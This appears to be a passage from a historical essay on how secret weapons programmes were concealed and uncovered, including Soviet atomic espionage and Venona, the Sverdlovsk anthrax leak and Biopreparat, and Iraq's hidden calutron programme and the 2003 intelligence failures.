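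Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, sought out Soviet intelligence while on leave in the autumn of 1944. His information on implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm it. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also worked on implosion, though he presumably knew more about parts than about theory. He used his wife Ruth to pass information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers spying for Moscow. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know of one another's spying, which probably made their reports more convincing in Moscow, where Beria still had to worry about planted information.

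A fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, was a technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), he had only a limited view of the project, whereas Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone. Compartmentalisation could restrict what a technician gave away, but it could not keep the design from a physicist helping to create it. The 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaks that the security staff handled probably did far less harm than Fuchs alone.

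By the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the project's progress, which was the secret the army had kept best at home. Beria received reports that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July; the test took place on 16 July. But Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. He thinks Hiroshima surprised Stalin and led him to bring forward his attack on Japanese forces by two days.

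### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely based on the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. OSTI estimates that espionage saved 12 to 18 months or more, and in 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Holloway thought the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Flerov said "maybe one or two years at most" in an interview described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Wellerstein leans towards thinking that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time without spies, because building one depends mainly on resources.

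The disagreement is about what was delaying the Soviet project. A stolen design saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last part finished. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium, and it found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, told Holloway that about 100 tons of uranium oxide seized in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started only in June 1948 and had serious problems. This evidence supports Wellerstein. But the spies' warning about plutonium let Soviet designers start on implosion before they had any plutonium. Without the warning, they might have discovered the problem only after the plutonium arrived.

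Soviet secrecy also made the intelligence less useful. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so some assumed that another group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for scientific intuition. Khariton's team had to check everything in Fuchs's description in case it was unreliable. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew without help from spies that a bomb would work. The intelligence plausibly saved the Soviet programme about a year, but that estimate depends on how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved implosion alone, which nobody can know.

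### What Germany and Japan heard

Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the Americans caught most of its agents quickly and none got inside the project. Germany and Japan also had no regular means of photographing Tennessee or Washington State from the air, so they were poorly placed to spot the enormous sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Some information did reach Germany. Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading nuclear physicist, heard from an informant in Switzerland that the Americans had built a new heavy water plant. This was true, although heavy water was a sideline of the American project. In 1944 a German official asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the United States had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg gave conflicting accounts of his reply. In one he said it was impossible, and in another he said it was "absolutely possible".

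According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), the best evidence of German ignorance is a list of questions from early 1945. Berlin sent them to a radio station that it believed one of its agents was running, unaware that the FBI controlled it. Berlin asked where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium and how they shielded workers from neutrons. It did not ask about enrichment, and whoever wrote the questions seems not to have known that huge reactors using graphite instead of heavy water were already running at Hanford. The questions read like requests for help with a German reactor.

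Groves had used captured agents to deceive Berlin the year before. His security staff wanted to tell Berlin that nobody in America was working on atomic energy. According to Stan Norris, a historian who commented on Wellerstein's article, Groves thought a small effort would be more believable than none, and had the message name a few uninvolved people at a few universities. Wellerstein replied that a better-organised enemy would have wondered what had happened to Fermi.

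German physicists had the same chance as Flerov to notice the silence in the journals. Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, remarked on it after the war in Europe had ended, while the British were holding him and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a bugged country house. German officials had decided in 1942 that a bomb would take immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The physicists also believed that their own uranium research was well ahead of everyone else's, so they had little reason to check. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

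The Farm Hall transcripts are imperfect evidence. The German originals are apparently lost, the physicists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing. German intelligence may also have known things it never told the scientists. Wellerstein concludes that any inkling it had was not developed and did not reach several of the top physicists.

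Japanese experts guessed correctly that the project existed but underestimated its progress. A navy committee that met between July 1942 and March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), the committee thought Japan would need ten years, and then disbanded. Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading nuclear physicist, apparently also doubted that the Americans could finish a bomb during the war, as Herbert York, an American nuclear weapons expert, recalled in Guinnessy's *Atomic Plans Return to Japan*.

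### The Allies' mistake about Germany

The Allies made the opposite mistake. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence to support this, but assumed that the Germans knew what he knew and had started earlier. The argument helped him press for faster work on his own project. German experts reasoned in much the same way, using their own difficulties to judge what the Americans could achieve.

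By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. It had a source in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. British officials could also follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a vast secret project, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but told the British in January 1944 that he "cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The Germans had uranium, and The New York Review of Books notes that they were also accumulating heavy water, which had no known use except in a chain reaction.

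Groves reasonably treated missing a German bomb as a worse error than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm would waste money and effort, while a missed bomb could destroy London. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, adds that the uncertainty was also convenient for Groves, because the threat of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find out what the Germans had done. They seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Goudsmit still wanted more confirmation, and Groves was not fully convinced until the mission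 captured the remaining people and materials in the spring of 1945. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project involved about 1,000 people in all.

The size of the American programme made it easier to rule out a foreign one. Robert Furman, who went to Japan after the war to look for a bomb project, said that a 40,000-foot warehouse did not worry him because Oak Ridge had a million feet. This comparison would have misled him if someone had found a way to make a bomb in a much smaller plant, and he could make it only because the United States had occupied Japan.

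### Reading the old cables

American officials discovered most of the Soviet spies by decrypting messages several years after they were sent. In February 1943 the army's codebreakers began studying thousands of Soviet diplomatic cables, in a programme later called Venona. Soviet clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook and then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver had. A message encrypted this way is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice, but the makers of the pads had apparently duplicated some pages.

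Codebreakers could cancel out a pad number that had been used twice. Suppose one clerk adds the pad number 5378 to the code number 2143, digit by digit without carrying, and sends 7411. Another clerk adds the same pad number to 6120 and sends 1498. Subtracting the second cable from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gives 6023, which is also the difference between the two code numbers. The codebreakers still had to work out what the code numbers meant, and for the cables of 1944 and 1945 they did so without ever seeing the codebook.

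American codebreakers' success in reading Soviet cables depended on how many pages of cipher key the Soviets had duplicated. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) says that they could read 49 per cent of the 1944 messages from the New York station of the KGB, as the agency calls the Soviet civilian intelligence service, but only 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. The cables used cover names for agents, so the FBI had to compare details in the messages with people's jobs, travels and families. The agent Julius Rosenberg was easier to identify because a cable gave his wife's name as Ethel.

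The FBI identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949, more than seven years after he began spying and around the time of the first Soviet test. His confession in January 1950 led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold, then to Greenglass, and through him to the Rosenbergs. Hall admitted nothing, and the government never prosecuted him because it had too little evidence apart from the cables, which it would not reveal in court, according to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*.

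By then Venona was a secret mainly from the American public, because at least two Soviet agents had learned of it. Kim Philby, a British official, received summaries of the translations as part of his job, and William Weisband worked among the codebreakers. The United States did not declassify the programme until 1995. The FBI learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, after he had left for the Soviet Union, but historians did not publicly confirm that he had been a spy until 2019.

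## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1973 to 1992

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for more than seventeen years in peacetime, while the Manhattan Project needed about three years of secrecy in wartime. The Soviet programme breached a treaty that the country had helped to write. Its scale stayed hidden largely because a factory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines or antibiotics.

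### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and Britain was proposing a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allowed work on defences against them. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

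Part of the motive was scientific. The Soviet state had suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Soviet officials also distrusted the American announcement. The FBI and the US Army had given them some reason to, by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this deception only in 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that the deception influenced the Soviet decision.

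Zilinskas notes that the programme had a higher classification than the Soviet nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. A government can admit to having nuclear weapons and hope they deter its enemies, but the Soviet government could not admit to this programme. It therefore had to hide the programme's existence as well as its details.

### A pharmaceutical company with a second purpose

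The 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which used the address Post Office Box A-1968, ran the programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1974 that developed and made pharmaceuticals. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 staff, five main military research institutes and several production plants. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across the whole programme, including those of the defence, health and agriculture ministries. A review of the history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the programme's workforce at 65,000.

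The pharmaceutical cover was convincing because it was partly true. Biopreparat did make medicines, and a fermenter, the steel tank in which a factory grows bacteria, can hold a vaccine strain one month and a weapon strain the next. The programme also kept much of its production capacity in reserve. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start making biological agents if the leadership expected a major war, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. Until they were ordered to start, they needed no more power, cooling or transport than a civilian factory, so satellite photographs would show nothing unusual for a drug plant. Hanford and Oak Ridge, by contrast, needed machinery on too large a scale to pass for ordinary industry.

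Officials in the programme used cover stories, which they called "legends", to give each secret activity a peaceful or defensive purpose. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how these worked for people with different levels of access. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the overall purpose of their work. The legend for research on a dangerous virus might be that it was for developing a vaccine. A regional official who asked what the local Biopreparat institute was doing was told that it worked on defence against biological attack and therefore had to be secret.

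The Soviet Union hid Ferment, its programme to develop biological weapons against people, behind a real defensive programme called Problem 5. Under Problem 5, the country's anti-plague institutes worked on defences against dangerous diseases. Biopreparat scientists with the right clearance knew that it served as cover. Most of the scientists working on Problem 5 did not know that Ferment existed, though they had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the military. An outsider who questioned them would have heard an honest account of defensive research.

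Only people with a special "F" clearance could know that the programme was developing weapons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave them a cover story too, telling them at briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had found this story crude, but it gave the rest a reason to feel they were doing their duty.

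Few of the staff knew the programme's secret. If 65,000 people had known it, it would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting eighteen years, by Grimes's formula with his lowest leak rate. A ventilation system caused the first serious failure of secrecy.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 4 April 1979, people in the southern districts of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began falling ill with fever and coughs. In Dossier Center's Russian investigation *Ужасы нашего городка* (roughly, "Horrors of our little town"), a doctor remembered four deaths in her hospital in one night. On 11 April, laboratory tests confirmed anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by inhaling the bacterium's spores.

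The authorities blamed the outbreak on meat. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city were dying of it. Officials put up posters about uninspected meat and burned any they found in vehicles at roadblocks. Other measures fitted this explanation less well. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which made more sense as a response to contaminated air than to bad meat.

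News of the outbreak reached the West early in 1980, through a magazine published in Frankfurt and then the *New York Times*. American officials concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, and that the victims had inhaled it. The Soviet government denied this. The disease and the site gave the Americans grounds for suspicion, but they had no access to patients, records or the compound.

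Some American scientists doubted the charge, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He had helped to discredit the Reagan administration's claim that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain"; the samples turned out to be bee droppings full of pollen. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the Sverdlovsk outbreak came to the United States and presented the official account in detail. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

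One author of the written Soviet account was Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister during the outbreak. Zilinskas (2016) also lists him as a general and a former deputy head of the Soviet biological defence programme. He was well placed to know the truth, and an American audience could easily take him for an ordinary public health official.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The Russian government had drawn up a list of 68 dead from KGB records in order to compensate their families. The researchers interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, talked to survivors or their families, read gravestones and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three names after a re-examination of tissue samples cast doubt on the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths.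 Including 11 survivors brought the total to 77 cases.

The team held the interviews to find out where people had been before they fell ill. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, living and dead, and marked each one's probable daytime location on a map, using workplaces for those with day jobs and homes for pensioners and night workers. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, and three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there. If contaminated meat had been the source, the cases would have followed where people bought or ate food, and it is hard to see why they would have clustered by where people spent the working day.

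Five of the patients helped the team narrow down the date of exposure. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and they went home each evening. They had therefore probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week, and the first victims fell ill on 4 April. The team then checked wind records from the city's airport, which it got from an archive in Colorado. Between 2 April and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed a wind from that direction.

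Anthrax had also killed livestock in six villages, all on the same line extended into the countryside, the farthest of them 50 kilometres from the compound. The first losses with a documented diagnosis were two sheep on 5 April. Burgasov gave the team documents on these deaths. The wind explained the animal deaths as well as the human deaths, which the Soviet account had blamed on the infected animals.

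Sceptics had argued that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases next to the compound than farther away. The researchers used a standard model of how a plume spreads to explain why cases could also be common well downwind. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose along the plume's centre falls by a factor of 40, but the plume also widens and covers more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4.

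Some questions remained. Other documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, before the supposed release, though the team found no confirmed diagnosis for it. Nobody could explain why there were no victims under 24. The death toll may also have been higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105. These gaps barely weaken the main finding, because the map, the reservists' timetable, the wind and the livestock all indicate the same place and day. Meselson called the evidence "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

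Meselson and colleagues proved that the anthrax came from the compound, and estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. Officials at the site said they had been working on a better vaccine, but Meselson and colleagues wrote that the activities there and the cause of the release were still unknown. Zilinskas (2016), however, says that the institute's main function was to mass-produce germs for weapons, and that the authorities moved this production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan soon after the accident.

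### The man who walked into the embassy

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. Leitenberg dates this to late October and Zilinskas (2016) to March. Pasechnik described a programme that was by some accounts ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. Counting from the 1971 decision, those agencies took about nine years to become suspicious over Sverdlovsk and almost twice that to learn the programme's scale. The public waited longer, since no newspaper named Pasechnik until 1994.

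The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in private. They made a joint protest in March 1990, and their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg's evidence from Politburo papers shows that Gorbachev knew about it, although his military officials habitually lied to him.

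In 1991 Gorbachev's government let a joint American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, drawing on a *New Yorker* article by Richard Preston, describes laboratories and production lines that the hosts had cleaned and sterilised before the visitors arrived. One British inspector told Preston that the officials "just sat there and lied to us". The inspectors knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and they left more convinced that he was right. But a careful drug company would also sterilise its fermenters, and the hosts could still attribute everything on show to medicine or defence.

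Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had acknowledged a military cause for the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional party chief at the time. But he left the officers who had run the programme in their posts, and after further defections the American and British governments said in September that the work was still going on. Russia then promised access to the Ministry of Defence's biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three of the sites have stayed closed.

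Kanatzhan Alibekov, now Ken Alibek, was one of the later defectors. As Biopreparat's first deputy director, he had seen the organisation from its headquarters, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. Alibek says in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat. His confirmation of Pasechnik's account mattered because Western governments had relied heavily on it.

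Historians treat some of Alibek's claims with caution. He has said that the Soviet Union prepared germ warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg reports finding no evidence of them. The delivery systems Leitenberg could document were sprays and small bombs for aircraft. These aircraft could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which suggests that the likely targets were Europe and China. Alibek also says that the Sverdlovsk accident happened on the last Friday in March, after a worker removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. The filter story may well be true, but the date conflicts with the evidence of the reservists, who did not arrive until the following Monday.

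Compartmentalisation limits what any of these witnesses can prove. Zilinskas (2016) points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the military meant to use the weapons, and that their statements about it were educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. When Zilinskas wrote in 2006, nobody from the Ministry of Defence's own programme had spoken truthfully about it in public. Historians know most about the part of the programme that had a civilian cover.

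### New buildings at Sergiev Posad

One of the three closed sites is a military virology institute near Sergiev Posad, north-east of Moscow, which worked on smallpox and Ebola as weapons in Soviet times. Warrick and Ley's *Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past*, published in the *Washington Post* in October 2024, used commercial images from Planet Labs and Maxar and reported that construction had begun there a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Lowy Institute, the images showed ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet, several of them with features of laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens. Militarnyi's *Russia expands biological weapons research center* reports that Western experts thought these laboratories would meet BSL-4, the highest containment standard.

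Analysts can use satellite images to date and measure construction and to spot fences. A high-containment laboratory also needs powerful ventilation and filters to stop anything escaping, and this equipment is often bulky enough to be visible from above. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed why a programme would not want to skimp on it.

But a laboratory that tests vaccines against Ebola needs the same ventilation as one that turns Ebola into a weapon. The American government has said that Russia is modernising Soviet-era infrastructure that could support an offensive programme today. The institute's head calls the site part of the country's biological defence system, according to The Geopost. The pictures fit both descriptions, and even sampling inside the building, which can be close to conclusive for uranium, might not show which is right, because a defensive laboratory has good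 reason to keep dangerous germs.

The evidence is weaker for an island in a reservoir in Tver region. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence published a satellite image of a complex there and called the complex a secret biological laboratory, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Intelligence*. Ukraine is at war with Russia, which has itself made false claims about Ukrainian laboratories, and a spokesman for the same agency said only that the site "may" be doing weapons research, according to NV's *HUR*. Journalists then found some independent support. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links the site to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the military, and Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове* identifies its director as a military man. The island location proves little, since Germany also keeps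 its national institute for animal diseases on an island, for safety.

Leaked documents have revealed more about Compound 19, which is still a military laboratory, than images or residents' online posts have. Dossier Center's images from above show rows of apartment blocks with workspaces behind them, and the posts mention a closed village shop and boys breaking into a bomb shelter. The documents describe a laboratory opened in the late 2010s, for about $2.9 million, to make peptides, small molecules that regulate the body. They also show that the institute bought some of its Western equipment through front companies. A biologist who read them found the production routine but wondered why a secret military site was making something that dozens of civilian institutes already make. The biologist also wondered why the site was testing the product on animals as an inhaled spray.

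Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not proof of a weapon. Leitenberg told Dossier Center that a laboratory effect has no military use without a munition or sprayer to deliver it. A Russian scientist familiar with the current programme said a small group with standard equipment could do this kind of research without any outward sign.

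## The Iraqi programme missed before 1991 and the weapons wrongly reported in 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence missed most of an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme with about 27,000 staff. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons it no longer had. The first mistake helped cause the second, because analysts who had overlooked a hidden programme were determined not to overlook another.

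### A method that experts thought obsolete

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha. The next year Iraqi scientists there began working secretly on several ways to enrich uranium. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later uncovered this work, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq had relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge.

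The machine, called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into an arc. The radius of the arc grows with the square root of the atom's mass. Uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, is about 1.3 per cent lighter than uranium-238, so its arc has a radius about 0.6 per cent smaller. The main Iraqi machines had a radius of 1.2 metres, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. After half a circle of that size, the two isotopes are about 15 millimetres apart, far enough to land in separate containers.

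Each machine, however, produces very little. Iraq planned to install 70 at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which together would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, or less than half a kilogram each. The machines also needed a great deal of electricity. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War in favour of gaseous diffusion, and foreign experts did not expect anyone to go back to it.

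Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, points out that calutrons were obsolete only for a country that cared about cost. Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Its engineers started from published Manhattan Project data and added modern computer controls designed to keep the machines running more than half the time. Export controls did not cover the parts. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the equipment would have attracted attention.

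Gsponer (2001) disputes the claim that nobody knew about Iraq's calutron programme before inspectors found it in 1991. He says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons, but he did not write a report on this until 1995.

### Why Tarmiya escaped notice

Iraq hid its purchases by splitting up the work. The magnets weighed more than 50 tons each. The state electricity company ordered their iron cores from a European foundry as rough castings, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi factories machined the cores to their final shape. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings at Tarmiya, and the Iraqis used its plans to build a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat.

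Tarmiya had no air defences or rings of fences to mark it as important, although it stood inside a large military exclusion zone. Its main power line ran underground. IAEA inspectors had no reason to go there, because they checked only nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Even at Tuwaitha, they visited little more than a quarter of the site. The agency could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and there is no record of a government asking for one in Iraq.

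In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the American president, traces much of what later went wrong to the agencies' shock at learning how mistaken they had been.

### The defector and the trucks

During the war American planners knew about Tarmiya but thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. A plane diverted from another mission hit the site's largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans that the building mattered. Bombers then destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

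The ceasefire required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and to let inspectors go anywhere. The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and found Tuwaitha in ruins. After the bombing, someone had wrecked some of the buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what the buildings had been for. Iraq said that Tarmiya had made electrical transformers, but the team saw that the site had used far more power than such a factory needed. Two buildings beside the main hall held 132 transformers of one megawatt each.

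While the team was in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Overhead pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Inspectors also took swipe samples, and laboratories found uranium particles with a mix of isotopes that did not match Iraq's declared work.

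The second team looked for the discs, which were parts of the magnets. On 23 June guards refused to let it into a military site where the equipment was, and when they opened the gates three days later the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another base without warning. Guards turned them away again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove about 30 kilometres around the base to catch the convoy, and took photographs while Iraqi security men shot at them.

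On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It called all this its "peaceful nuclear programme" in a letter quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the later British investigation into the 2003 war. In September inspectors acting on intelligence found weapon design papers and staff records in two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days, but the inspectors kept copies of the documents.

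Detection took about nine years from the start of enrichment work in 1982. It happened only because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections that few governments would otherwise allow.

### How far Iraq was from a bomb

Davis and Kay estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5 billion to $10 billion. They also estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists gives a later assessment that enrichment was "lagging far behind" and that the calutron plant was still years from completion.

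The later assessment looks more realistic. Eight of the 70 machines were running when the war began, none at its full design output, and Iraq had been installing about one a month since January 1990. At that rate Iraq would have installed the last one near the end of 1995, so the shorter estimate depends on Iraq working much faster. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced less than a kilogram of uranium, enriched to only a few per cent, while a weapon would need about 90 per cent.

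### Wider rights for inspectors

The discovery showed that the IAEA could confirm everything a country had declared and still miss a weapons programme. In the 1990s the agency began routinely taking swipe samples at declared nuclear sites. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its existing safeguards.

A country that adopts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples elsewhere to settle a question about undeclared work. But adoption is voluntary, which mattered in the later disputes over Syria and Iran. Sampling across a whole region also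 requires separate approval from the board.

These powers would probably have exposed the early calutrons at Tuwaitha, since inspectors could have taken samples in the buildings next to the declared reactors. They might not have exposed Tarmiya, because inspectors would have needed a reason to visit it first.

### Disarmament without witnesses

Iraq at first meant to keep part of its biological weapons programme after the Gulf War. When inspections were more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected, he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy the weapons secretly, so Iraq could not later prove that they were gone. Few Iraqis knew of these decisions, and even a well-placed spy might have reported in good faith that the weapons still existed.

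In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. Kamil then defected, and Iraq admitted that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the war and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. Iraq became more truthful after that, but American analysts had by then underestimated two of its programmes. The CIA's review of its own errors, *Misreading Intentions* (2006), finds that analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq had changed. The National Security Archive (2012) got the review declassified, and PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes this passage.

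Inspections ended in 1998. In December 2000 American agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. In October 2002 their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the president and other leaders, concluded that Iraq had taken such steps. The estimate also said that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons.

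### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear conclusion rested mainly on tubes of high-strength aluminium that Iraq began trying to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, where the government's main nuclear experts worked, thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets, and the IAEA agreed. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

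The CIA was more confident because army experts on conventional weapons considered the rocket explanation highly unlikely. These experts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which it was based, but the agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

The number of tubes also fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with these small rotors to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy said that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

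After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. It concluded that the tubes were for rockets, even though Iraq had kept trying to buy better tubes abroad while accepting lower-quality ones for the same rockets. The group attributed this to inefficiency and to engineers who tightened specifications because they feared their superiors. It also judged that Iraq had done no nuclear weapons design work since 1991, although Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

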